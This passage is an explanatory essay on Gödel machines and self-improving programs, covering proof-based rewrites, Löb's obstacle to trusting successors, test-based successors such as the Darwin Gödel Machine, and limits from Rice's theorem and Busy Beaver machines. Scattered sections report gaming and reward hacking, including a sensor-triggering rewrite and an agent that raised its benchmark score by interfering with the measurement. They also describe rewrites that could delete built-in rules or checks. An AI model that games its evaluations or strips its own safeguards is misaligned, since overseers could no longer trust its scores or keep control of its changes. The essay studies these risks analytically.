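No combination of these instructions can put an invalid step into a proof, so the machine doesn't need a separate proof checker.

The instruction *state2theorem* is unusual because it turns an observation into a theorem. This lets the machine use what it has learned from its environment. Running a program and reading its output may also be faster than deriving the output from the axioms. Reading takes time, so in Schmidhuber's example a request made at step 7,770,000 produces a theorem about step 7,775,555. Reading can also change the memory being read, so the instruction first checks whether the bits might change and, if so, adds no theorem. Steunebrink points out that automated reasoning usually relies on its data staying the same while it works, but they do not when they include the reasoner itself.

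### How a program can contain its own description

The initial-state axioms describe all the software at step 1, including the axioms themselves. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself as one of its parts, since the part would be shorter than the whole, but it can contain a shorter text and instructions for rebuilding the whole from it. The axioms can therefore describe themselves without an endless series of nested descriptions.

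The same trick works in English:

Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Applying the instruction to the quoted words produces the entire line, including the quotation. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine. John von Neumann used the same idea in the late 1940s to design a machine that builds copies of itself. The machine first copies its blueprint without interpreting it, then follows the blueprint to build the new machine. Kleene's recursion theorem generalizes the idea and implies that we can write any program so that it has access to its own source code.

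A Gödel machine can derive any part of its initial software as a theorem from its axioms. This gives it a complete description of its own mechanism, but it still has to derive its future behaviour, just as an outside forecaster would.

### From a candidate rewrite to the switch

A cycle begins when the searcher starts a proof technique. The technique writes a candidate rewrite in the scratch area, selects it as switchprog, and builds a proof. It then calls *check*, which requires the last line of the proof to be a target theorem:

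u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 0)

Here u is the expected utility, which also depends on the state of the environment, and switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. If the bit is 1, the machine runs switchprog; otherwise it keeps running its current software, including the search for other rewrites. The step t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time, and the theorem must apply to the moment the machine actually switches.

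If there isn't enough time left before t₁, *check* does nothing and the search continues. Otherwise it sets switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and hands control to switchprog, which can then overwrite all the software. Nothing else in the initial software can set switchbit or start switchprog. If a technique runs out of time before it reaches a target theorem, the searcher undoes the technique's changes to the scratch area and tries another technique.

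The proof only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the searcher. If the rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, it may be easy to prove that it is worthwhile without knowing how much reward it will bring.

### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every rewrite the machine makes by proving a target theorem is globally optimal, for any utility function it can express formally and assuming its axioms are consistent. Globally optimal here means that starting switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative later.

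The proof is short. Leaving switchbit at 0 means continuing the search, not keeping the current software forever, so the utility of that choice already includes the effects of every rewrite the searcher might find later. If waiting for one of those rewrites were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine should not be able to prove it.

The theorem adds little to the test itself, and the hard part is proving a target theorem. "Globally optimal" means only that switching to the new software is better than letting this particular machine carry on searching, not that the new software is the best possible.

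The first is the utility function. If it rewards the signal from a lever's sensor, a rewrite that triggers the sensor without moving the lever can pass the test, much as a useless answer can pass a loose check in Levin search.

The axioms matter just as much. If they wrongly state that pressing the lever at double speed is safe, when it breaks the lever, the machine could prove a target theorem for a harmful rewrite.

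The theorem's assumption that the axioms are consistent does not prevent this. Consistent axioms never lead to a contradiction, but they can still describe a lever falsely. For the guarantee to hold in the real world, the conclusions drawn from the axioms must also be true. Schmidhuber acknowledges that all physical hardware makes errors, and suggests that a realistic Gödel machine should treat its theorems as true only with some probability.

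Finally, the result depends on the initial proof searcher, because the searcher determines the value of waiting. A poor searcher makes waiting less valuable, so a mediocre rewrite can pass the test. Two machines with the same axioms and utility function but different searchers may therefore make different rewrites, each globally optimal in the theorem's sense.

### A machine with a lever

Suppose a machine has 1,000,000 steps left and has just pressed a lever. Its current program presses the lever every 10 steps and earns a reward of 1 each time, which would total 100,000. A candidate rewrite would take 1,000 steps, during which the machine couldn't press the lever. After that it would press every 5 steps, the fastest possible rate, and earn 999,000 / 5 = 199,800.

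This would nearly double the reward, but that isn't yet enough for a proof, because the target theorem compares 199,800 with the value of continuing to search, not with 100,000. Suppose that after 500 more steps the searcher would find a rewrite that gives the same speed and takes no time. The machine would earn 50 while waiting and 999,500 / 5 = 199,900 afterwards, for a total of 199,950. In general, an instant rewrite found after d steps brings the total to about 200,000 − d/10. The proof therefore has to rule out finding such a rewrite within 2,000 steps, since that would be at least as good as switching now.

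An axiom stating that every rewrite takes at least 1,000 steps closes the gap. If the machine waits d steps before starting a rewrite, it can then earn at most

d/10 + (999,000 − d)/5 = 199,800 − d/10,

which is less than 199,800 for any delay. Making two or more rewrites would take at least 2,000 steps and leave at most 199,600, and making none would earn 100,000. The target theorem follows, and the proof didn't need to identify any of the rewrites that the searcher might have found later.

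The axioms describe the searcher completely, so without this axiom a proof technique could in principle trace the searcher's next 2,000 steps and show that it will find no costless rewrite. But the technique would need the exact contents of the memory at t₁, and the memory changes while the technique is writing the proof.

Timing can matter too. If the machine were one step away from its next press, it could wait for that reward, start the same rewrite, and still earn 199,800. The argument would then show only that switching immediately is at least as good as waiting. For such cases, Schmidhuber offers a relaxed target theorem that replaces > with ≥, so the machine can switch once it has proved that the change will do no harm.

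In an example from Schmidhuber, the Gödel machine uses AIXItl as its initial solver. AIXItl starts with a long proof search that yields no reward. If the axioms describe a simple world in which pressing a lever is the best action, there may be a short proof that the machine should abandon this search and start pressing the lever.

### What a rewrite may change

Some rewrites are small, such as changing how the machine divides time between the solver and the searcher, or making the solver carry out experiments that are likely to be useful later. Schmidhuber expects that small changes will often be easier to justify than complete rewrites. He gives the example of an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. The agent may be able to prove that it should leave now, and work out the best route on the way.

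The machine can also change its axioms, for example by adding useful theorems it has already derived from them. Schmidhuber (2009) specifies in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* that such a change must be provably useful according to the old axioms.

The machine can even change its utility function and target theorem, but it must first prove that the change is useful according to its present utility function. This is Schmidhuber's reply to the common worry that the machine might adopt a bogus utility function that promises huge rewards for nothing. If the lever machine switched to a function that counts each press as a million, the switch would not by itself bring any more presses, so the machine could not prove it useful under the original function.

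Under the relaxed test, if changing the utility function would not affect the number of presses, the machine could prove that the change does no harm and then make it. The test protects expected reward, as measured by the old function, but not the function itself.

A rewrite may also delete the proof searcher. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the best policy is to repeat one simple action forever, as fast as possible. Once the lever machine presses every 5 steps, it has nothing left to improve, so it could delete the searcher. It would then have no way to correct a mistake in its axioms.

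Improvements can also go beyond software. A machine with a lifetime of 100 years might prove that it should spend the first 10 building faster hardware.

Zhang and colleagues show that, in a class of self-rewriting programs closely related to Gödel machines, no part of the source code is permanently safe from change. A rule written into the software is not guaranteed to survive, because a rewrite could remove both the rule and the code that enforces it. They conclude that unconditional protection has to come from outside the program, for example from hardware that the program cannot alter.

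### When no proof exists

Gödel proved that any consistent formal system of the usual kind that includes arithmetic can't prove some true statements. Schmidhuber accepts that even a Gödel machine with unlimited resources must therefore ignore some useful rewrites. A machine with limited resources must also ignore those it can't prove useful in time.

For some environments and utility functions, no target theorem is provable. The machine then keeps its initial software permanently, and the proof search only takes time away from the solver. The same happens if the axioms leave out something important. Suppose they do not specify the reward for pressing the lever every 5 steps. Pressing faster might double the reward, but the machine cannot prove this from the axioms. The Global Optimality Theorem still holds for this machine because it applies only to rewrites that a machine carries out, so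 it does not guarantee the quality of software that never changes.

Critics have also cited Rice's theorem as an objection. It says that no general method can decide non-trivial questions about what programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, whereas a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. The machine needs a proof about one particular rewrite, and some of these proofs are easy.

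Schmidhuber also argues that these limits should not worry us, because humans couldn't do much with an unprovable improvement either. This seems hasty, since people often adopt improvements after successful trials, without a proof. A Gödel machine can do something similar if its axioms specify how trial results should affect its expectations, which lets it use those results in a proof about expected utility. Without such axioms, it might not adopt an improvement even after a thousand successful trials.

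A Gödel machine is still a program after any number of rewrites, so the basic limits of computation still apply to it. For example, it cannot compute Kolmogorov complexity. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes proving that a change improves an agent's utility from proving that the agent can solve problems outside its available resources.

### Replacing proof with evidence

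By 2013, Steunebrink had built Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and modify itself at about 50 million points per second, and he considered the problem of self-inspection and self-modification solved. It was still unclear how well theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that included the provers themselves. In 2009, Schmidhuber had conceded that automated provers could not yet prove non-trivial theorems in reasonable time without human help. Provers have improved greatly since then, but even a perfect prover cannot make up for missing axioms about the world.

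More recent systems named after the Gödel machine have dropped the proof requirement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls it impractical and uses experiments instead. Its agents write software, including new versions of their own code. The system tests these versions on programming tasks, keeps an archive of agents and develops new ones from it.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025), Wu, Yin and colleagues let the user set a maximum probability, such as 5 per cent, that the system will ever accept a change that isn't an improvement. The system divides this allowance among its tests. It could allow an error rate of 2.5 per cent on the first test, 1.25 per cent on the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent. The guarantee depends on statistical assumptions and applies only to a specified measure of performance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker than a proof.

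Tests of this kind can show that a new version is better than the old one, but they do not compare switching now with everything the system might find by waiting. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) warns that a fixed measure of performance leaves such systems open to biased judges and reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the designers intended. Its design therefore lets the evaluators change too, but checks each new one against independent ground truth.

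### Predicting a Gödel machine

Until the first rewrite, a Gödel machine's outputs come from its initial solver, so anyone who has the software and the inputs can easily predict its next action by running a copy. The copy would also make the same rewrites at the same steps. Predicting further ahead requires knowing the future inputs and finding out whether a rewrite will replace the solver.

We can predict less about the results. If the axioms are true, every rewrite the original software makes has a higher expected utility than waiting, but the gain could be 100,000 rewards or a tiny fraction of one. The actual outcome may also be worse than expected. If no rewrite ever happens, the machine does only as well as its initial solver would with less running time.

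The time bound for bias-optimal search, t / P, also applies to the proof searcher, up to a constant factor. Suppose proof techniques use 64 equally likely instructions. For a technique of ten instructions, 1/P is then 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸. For four instructions it is still nearly 17 million, so the bound does not guarantee that a lever machine with a million steps left will find even a technique that short. Schmidhuber leaves open which useful theorems the designers should add as axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

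Whatever its inputs, the original software never starts a rewrite without a valid proof of a target theorem. If the hardware works as described, we can establish this by reading *check* and the other five instructions, without examining any proof techniques. But after the first rewrite, the new software may use a different test or none.

Schmidhuber answers the worry about later rewrites by saying that the first proof already takes them into account. The utility of switching includes everything that happens afterwards, so the machine won't adopt new software if the expected effect of later changes makes switching worse than waiting. This protects expected total utility, but it doesn't rule out individual bad rewrites whose expected harm is small compared with the benefits. It may also be hard to prove anything useful about successors that themselves rely on proofs, and Steunebrink mentions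 Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle.

The machine's future code is the hardest thing to predict. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their class of programs, a suitable chain of rewrites can lead to any program. The utility function and axioms limit which rewrites a particular Gödel machine will accept, but they usually allow more than one. In the lever example, we could prove in advance that a good rewrite must press the lever every 5 steps after as short an interruption as possible, but many different programs do that. The machine adopts the one whose proof the searcher completes first.

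We are equally uncertain about when the machine will first rewrite itself, and it may never do so. If it has a fixed lifespan and we know all its inputs, we can find out by running a copy to the end. If its lifespan has no limit, we may never find out by waiting, as with a Levin search for an answer that may not exist.

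## Whether a self-rewriting system can trust its successor

A Gödel machine that replaces itself with a fixed lever-pressing loop can work out everything the loop will do. It can't work out everything a successor will do if that successor keeps searching for proofs and rewriting itself, so it has to approve such a successor on general grounds. A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes this hard for any system that relies on proofs.

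### Approving a successor without foreseeing its moves

IBM's programmers couldn't predict which moves their chess computer, Deep Blue, would play against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe it would play to win. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) uses the term *Vingean reflection* for reasoning about a system whose exact outputs the reasoner can't predict. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is for people to predict anything smarter than themselves. The problem also arises within a single program. A chess program deciding whether to search for another minute can't predict what it will find, but it needs some basis for expecting the extra minute to help.

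Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that a program able to work out its successor's action in every situation would already be as capable as the successor. Working backwards from the last step, which is the usual way to plan and the one AIXI's equation uses, requires knowing those actions. They contrast a military drone, whose obedience to rules of engagement we could verify with existing methods, with an AI general that has to run a whole war.

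Soares and Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied the problem using agents that act only on formal proofs. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on proofs, but proofs are the best available model of abstract reasoning. A single proof can cover actions that nobody has listed, for example by showing that the lever will not break whatever the successor does.

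### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in a 2013 paper on tiling agents, agents whose successors keep the properties of the original. In a simplified version, a machine with a lever takes an action only after proving, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe for the lever. T is consistent and includes ordinary arithmetic. The machine is considering a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory.

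Write □P for "T proves P". The argument for approving the successor goes as follows:

1. From the successor's code, the machine can prove that if the successor takes an action a, then □Safe(a).
2. To approve the successor, it has to prove that if the successor takes a, then Safe(a).
3. The obvious way to get from one to the other is to prove □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every action a.
4. Löb's theorem says that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.
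5. T can therefore supply the missing step for every action only if it already proves that every action is safe, including hitting the lever with a hammer.

If T also proves that the hammer would break the lever, then T is inconsistent, contrary to our assumption. If every action is provably safe, the successor does not need to check its actions.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove P. T fails to prove P exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. "P is false" therefore contradicts T, so T proves P.

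This seems odd, because anyone who relies on T presumably believes that its theorems are true. Adding that belief to T as an axiom produces a stronger theory, and the problem returns for a successor that uses that theory. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the problem either, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with limited memory and time.

The post *escaping the loebian obstacle* suggests keeping the belief in T's soundness outside the formal logic, since people trust their own proofs all the time. One objection in the discussion is that an agent with this outside belief could trust agents that use T, but not agents that also hold it, so it still couldn't trust itself.

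Löb's theorem blocks only the general argument from "proved safe" to "safe". If the successor has just ten possible actions, the machine may be able to prove each one safe separately. But checking the actions in advance becomes impractical when there are very many.

### What the obstacle means for the Gödel machine

The Global Optimality Theorem still holds. It says that every rewrite the machine makes on the basis of a proof is better than waiting. We prove it from outside the machine, where we can argue that if the axioms are true, any target theorem the machine proves is also true. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this argument.

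In *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, Schmidhuber argues that the searcher needs only one proof to make a rewrite, and no further proofs about the quality of its future proofs, because the target theorem already accounts for later rewrites.

The obstacle arises when the machine tries to find that single proof. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers a Gödel machine that could keep its current proof searcher or switch to a slightly different one. To switch, it must prove that it will earn at least as much with the new searcher. The natural argument is that the new version will make only those rewrites it has proved useful. But to conclude from this that the rewrites will be useful, the machine needs the same step that Löb's theorem blocks.

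This casts doubt on Schmidhuber's suggestion that it may be easy to justify doubling the speed of a subroutine in the searcher. A faster searcher makes its rewrites sooner, which helps only if the rewrites are good.

The machine might avoid the difficulty by keeping the searcher on its old schedule and giving the time saved to the solver. Both futures would then include the same rewrites at the same steps, so a bad rewrite would count equally against each, and the proof could rely on the solver's extra reward alone. This works only if the solver's extra activity doesn't affect anything the later rewrites depend on.

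A participant in the discussion of *AI reflection problem* similarly argued that the Gödel machine avoids some of the trouble with Löb's theorem because it compares new code with old. Oddly, the machine may therefore be willing to turn itself into an agent that it would not approve as a replacement built by other means. Another participant asked whether the machine would ever rewrite itself in a complicated environment, where the best strategy may be incomputable or the axioms may be too weak to prove that it is best. Löb's theorem would then be only one of several reasons for the search to go on forever.

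The two sides are compatible because Schmidhuber proved what follows once the machine has a proof, while Fallenstein and Soares ask whether it can find one. The obstacle does no harm when the new software is a simple loop. It matters most when the machine tries to improve its proof searcher, which is the ability that sets the Gödel machine apart from Levin search.

### Using weaker and weaker theories

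One way round the obstacle is for each successor to use a weaker theory than its predecessor. The weakest theory, T₀, could be ordinary arithmetic, and each later theory would be the one before it plus axioms stating that whatever that earlier theory proves is true. A machine that uses T₁₀₀₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₉₉₉. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and a machine that rewrites itself once a day runs out of theories in less than three years.

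Herreshoff found a way to continue the descent forever, which is now known as Marcello's waterfall. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop, explains that this method leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose a machine has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. If it can prove that its successor will get the button pressed, it can leave the job to the successor. The successor can reason the same way about the next version, and so can every later version, so the button never gets pressed.

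Fallenstein's version, the consistency waterfall, avoids the paradox. Each theory proves only that the next one is consistent, which is weaker than proving that all its theorems are true. That is still enough for a rule such as "never break the lever". If the lever did break, a finite record of events would show it, so the successor's theory could prove that the lever broke and, being consistent, couldn't also prove that it never breaks. But no finite record can refute the claim that the button will eventually be pressed, so the machine can't use its successor's proof of that claim as a reason to wait.

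However, this kind of trust covers only goals whose failure would show up in a finite time, such as "press the button by step 100" but not "press the button eventually". The machine also has to move to a different theory at every stage, so it can't approve an exact copy of itself. According to *Vingean Reflection*, agents of this kind would try to rewrite themselves every time they examined their own code.

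Another approach, model polymorphism, uses one theory throughout but adds a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. The agent may conclude from a proof of a statement about κ only the same statement about κ − 1. For example, if its successor proves that the lever will be safe for κ steps, the agent may rely on κ − 1 of them. The agent can then trust exact copies of itself about later decisions, but not about the decision it faces now.

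*Vingean Reflection* suggests two further tests. In one, the notebook problem, an agent proves a difficult theorem, writes it down and reads it again a week later. It can infer that it once had a proof, but it still can't conclude that the theorem is true. Nik Weaver's proposal solves this problem by letting the agent act on "P is provable" as if it were P.

It doesn't solve the imitation problem, in which an agent sees an exact copy of itself choose an action in the same situation and could save work by doing the same. One objection to letting an agent copy decisions is that if someone reliable told it that it was about to take some action, it might conclude that the action must be safe and take it for that reason. The summary therefore requires the copy to have made the decision on its own.

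### Using probabilities

An agent could also settle for being nearly sure. Paul Christiano's approach, which Yudkowsky presented in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about those probabilities. The agent knows its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not exactly.

The margin prevents a familiar paradox. Let Q be the statement "the agent gives Q a probability below 0.5". If the agent gave Q a probability of 0.3, it would know this was below 0.5, so it would be certain Q was true. If it gave Q a probability of 0.7, it would be certain Q was false. The only stable probability is exactly 0.5. The agent then knows that its probability is extremely close to 0.5, but not whether it is below 0.5.

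This approach has its own version of the procrastination paradox, and at the time of the workshop nobody knew whether it overcame the Löbian obstacle. Soares and Fallenstein note that many of the difficulties carry over from formal proofs to the early probabilistic logics.

More recent work studies agents that maximise expected utility instead of acting on proofs. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong had noted that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but had not shown that such agents would preserve their properties in their successors. The paper sketches some results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy in advance instead of reconsidering it after each observation. This approach gives a weaker assurance, because a high expected utility is compatible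 with a small chance of disaster.

### Keeping the checker fixed

A simpler solution, proposed in the discussion of *AI reflection problem*, is to separate the proof searcher from the program that acts in the world, and never replace the searcher. When the searcher proves that a different acting program would do better, it swaps that program in. The searcher would find many easy improvements without having to prove anything about its own successors.

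The searcher would remain as slow as it was at the start, though the acting program could be one that improves itself. The design also assumes that the acting program cannot interfere with the searcher, which would be false for a robot that digs up its own computer.

Something similar may be practical for ordinary software. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs should attach a proof to every modification, and argues that progress in software verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting. If the checker stays fixed, each accepted change preserves the properties that the checker requires, but not necessarily properties that nobody thought to include.

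### Testing the successor instead

*Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) dealt with how a running program can inspect and modify itself. Steunebrink's Sleight later solved that part of the problem but not the proof search. More recent systems named after the Gödel machine replace the proof search with tests.

The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 starts with a single programming agent, which consists of a fixed language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The agent edits its own code in response to tasks it failed, and the system tests the new version. Versions that still work join the archive even if they score lower than their parents, because a poor version may lead to a good one later.

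After 80 rounds, the system had raised its score from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, its score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that compares several solutions before choosing one. In a separate experiment, an agent raised its score by interfering with the measurement instead of fixing the fault.

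Picking the best of many versions makes luck look like progress. If 80 versions each had an even chance of solving each of 200 tasks, the best would typically score about 59 per cent, even though none was better than the others. A rise of 30 points is too large to be explained by luck of this kind, but some of the smaller steps along the way may not have been real improvements.

The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the Löbian obstacle because it never tries to prove that its successors reason correctly, but it also loses the guarantee that each accepted rewrite is better than waiting. A good test score is evidence of how the new agent will perform on similar tasks. It is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks, and it provides no direct evidence about the versions that the new agent will write.

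The *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which Schmidhuber and colleagues introduced later in 2025, addresses the last of these problems. They found that the agents with the best scores often didn't have the best descendants, so their system rates each agent by the performance of all its descendants. Suppose agent A scores 50 per cent and its descendants average 45, while agent B scores 40 and its descendants average 55. The system would favour B, even though A's own score is higher.

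The system used less computing time than earlier methods. It developed its best agent using the language model GPT-5 mini. When the researchers ran that agent on the larger GPT-5, it matched the best verified results of human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, exact knowledge of how well an agent's descendants would perform is enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's choices. In practice, the system can only estimate that performance from descendants it has already built and tested, so a promising agent with few descendants may get a poor rating by chance.

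The Red Queen Gödel Machine of 2026 develops its evaluators and agents together in limited stages. Zhang and colleagues explain that the limited stages keep the measure of success from shifting too erratically. But a higher score in a later stage may still be partly due to a different evaluator.

### A claimed equivalence with introspective programs

In a July 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues claim that a class of introspective programs is equivalent to the Gödel machine. Each program simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own source code, guarantees that such programs exist.

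The equivalence holds only after Zhang and colleagues make two substitutions and add the Gödel machine's axioms and utility function. They replace the general evaluator with one that accepts a rewrite only if the simulation contains a valid proof of a target theorem, and the general method of modification with Schmidhuber's proof searcher. Their theorem therefore shows that adding the Gödel machine's main parts to an introspective program can produce a Gödel machine. It gives no optimality guarantee for an introspective program that judges its rewrites by benchmark scores.

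The definition of equivalence also leaves out running time. Two systems count as equivalent if they start with the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order and respond to the same inputs with the same outputs between rewrites. But a Gödel machine's utility depends on how many steps it uses. If simulating each step of the lever machine took ten steps, the introspective version would press the lever a tenth as often. A proof that a rewrite was worthwhile for the original machine might not hold for the slower one.

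The proof matches the two systems' rewrites one by one, on the grounds that both rewrite themselves exactly when the original check accepts a proof. This works as long as each new version keeps that check. A Gödel machine may remove or replace it, and the argument doesn't cover rewrites made after that.

Zhang and colleagues mention that Löb's theorem rules out complete formal self-proof. But their equivalence does not help the program find a proof about a successor that itself relies on proofs, so the Löbian obstacle applies to introspective programs of this kind as well as to Gödel machines.

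None of these theorems is about existing language models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models can monitor and predict some of their own behaviour ("quasi-introspection"), but that there is no evidence they have the complete access to their own workings that the formal model requires. They conjecture that an AI system needs full introspection to keep improving itself without outside help. As evidence that current methods stall, they cite experiments in which models stopped improving after a few rounds of criticising their own answers. Some of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

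A theorem in the paper gives the conjecture some support. According to the theorem, if a program can compute and make any edit to its own code, and receives none of that code from outside, it must contain a compressed description of itself and the machinery to expand it. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine don't need such a description, because they can read their code from ordinary files. Zhang and colleagues count this as outside help, along with the benchmarks used to decide which versions to keep.

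## Theorems that limit what can be known about a fully specified program

The Löbian obstacle limits what a program can prove about its own successors. Other theorems apply to any forecaster, inside or outside the system, who tries to predict what a program will do from its full text. Each theorem rules out something quite specific, but people often overstate them.

### Rice's theorem

Turing's halting theorem concerns whether a program stops. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended it to almost every question about what programs compute. A property of programs is behavioural if it depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial behavioural property, no program can correctly decide, for every program it receives, whether that program has the property.

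The proof turns any such decider into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose a decider could always determine whether a controller for the lever machine would ever output the command HAMMER. To find out whether some program h halts, we write a controller that first runs h and then, if h stops, outputs HAMMER. This controller outputs HAMMER exactly when h halts, so the decider's answer for the controller also answers the question about h. The same method works for other properties. If a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, we replace the HAMMER step with any program that has it. If such a program has the property, we use a replacement that lacks it.

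The theorem doesn't apply to a program's length or running time, which are not behavioural properties in this sense. It also doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", or prevent us from writing programs that clearly have the property we want. For example, we can take any controller, however obscure, and add a filter that changes every HAMMER to PRESS just before output. The combined program clearly never outputs HAMMER, for the same reason that Levin search clearly prints only answers that pass its check.

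Schmidhuber is therefore right to reply that the theorem concerns all programs at once, while a Gödel machine needs a proof about one rewrite in a limited lifetime. Any question about a program's first N steps can be answered by running it for N steps.

No general shortcut exists for predicting whether a program will stop within N steps. Suppose a method could always tell in N/2 steps. We could write a program that applies this method to itself, then loops forever if the answer is "yes" and stops at once if it is "no". If the answer is "no", the program stops after slightly more than N/2 steps, which is within N, so the method is wrong either way. Particular programs may still have shortcuts. For example, we can tell that a program that counts to a trillion will finish without running it.

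### Single machines that resist proof

A particular program either halts or doesn't, so either a trivial program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" correctly answers whether it halts. The halting problem is therefore always solvable for a single program, but we may be unable to prove which answer is right.

Michel (2004), in *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers*, gives a short argument that any consistent formal theory T whose theorems a program can list one by one will fail to prove, for some programs that run forever, that they do. Suppose T could prove this for every such program. We could then find out whether any given program halts by running it while listing T's theorems, because eventually either the program would stop or a proof that it never stops would appear. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

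Michel also describes what such a program might look like. For example, it could list T's theorems and stop if it finds a proof that it never stops. We can write this program because Kleene's recursion theorem gives a program access to its own code. If the program stopped, T would have proved that it never stops. But T could also prove that it does stop, by following the run step by step, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, the program runs forever and T cannot prove that it does. Our own proof assumes that T is consistent, which T cannot prove.

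Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, asked how small such a program can be. They used ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, on which most of modern mathematics rests. Their programs are two-symbol Turing machines that start on a blank tape. They measured size by the number of states. Each state has one rule per symbol, specifying what to write, which way to move and which state comes next.

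The obvious design lists everything ZFC can prove and halts if it finds a contradiction, such as a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that this machine runs forever, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. To use fewer states, Yedidia and Aaronson instead built a machine that searches for a counterexample to a statement about graphs, which the logician Harvey Friedman had linked to the consistency of a stronger theory. They wrote the program in their own language, Laconic, and compiled it into a machine with 7,910 states.

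BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* notes that Friedman never published a proof of the result this machine depends on. Later machines search for contradictions directly and are much smaller. Stefan O'Rear reached 748 states in 2016, and Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025. The record then fell from 335 to 215 in ten days in October 2026, partly with help from AI models. Simpler axioms accounted for part of the reduction. In a Mastodon post about a 230-state machine from that month, theHigherGeometer (2026) observed that the machine's theory is consistent exactly when ZFC is, but seems to need only one axiom scheme (a template that generates infinitely many axioms).

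A machine with 215 states has 430 rules, so at ten bits per rule its complete specification takes about 540 bytes. Most mathematicians are confident that ZFC is consistent and therefore that the machine will never stop. They could also use stronger axioms to prove that it never stops, but they would then have to trust those axioms.

The same difficulty can arise in an ordinary program. Suppose a controller presses a lever, simulates the 215-state machine in the background, and outputs HAMMER if the simulation ever stops. ZFC can't prove that this controller will never output HAMMER, although hardly anyone would expect it to. A sensible engineer would delete the simulation. Engineers can choose programs they can verify, so programs whose behaviour can't be proved matter less to them than to someone who has to predict any program they are given.

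### How small could such a machine be?

The Busy Beaver function BB(k) is the largest number of steps taken by any k-state machine that halts. BB(4) is 107, so a four-state machine that is still running after 107 steps will run forever. Knowing BB(k) is therefore enough to determine whether any k-state machine halts, given the time to run it.

No program can compute BB(k) for every k, because such a program would solve the halting problem. BB also grows faster than any computable function. A computer-checked proof shows that BB(5) is 47,176,870, but BB(6) is still unknown. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, finding it requires determining whether Antihydra, a six-state machine with only twelve rules, halts. This depends on an unsolved problem similar to the Collatz problem, which asks where a number ends up if we keep applying a simple arithmetic rule to it.

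Nobody has shown that Antihydra's behaviour is unprovable, and someone may still settle it. ZFC can prove the value of BB(5) but not of BB(215), if its axioms are sound. Aaronson has conjectured that ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(20) either.

### The Riemann and Goldbach machines

Yedidia and Aaronson also built a machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Bernhard Riemann proposed this hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859. The machine checks an equivalent statement about whole numbers, one case after another. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* gives its size as 5,372 states. All its rules were public for ten years, but nobody knew whether it would ever halt. Running it could have settled the question only if it had halted.

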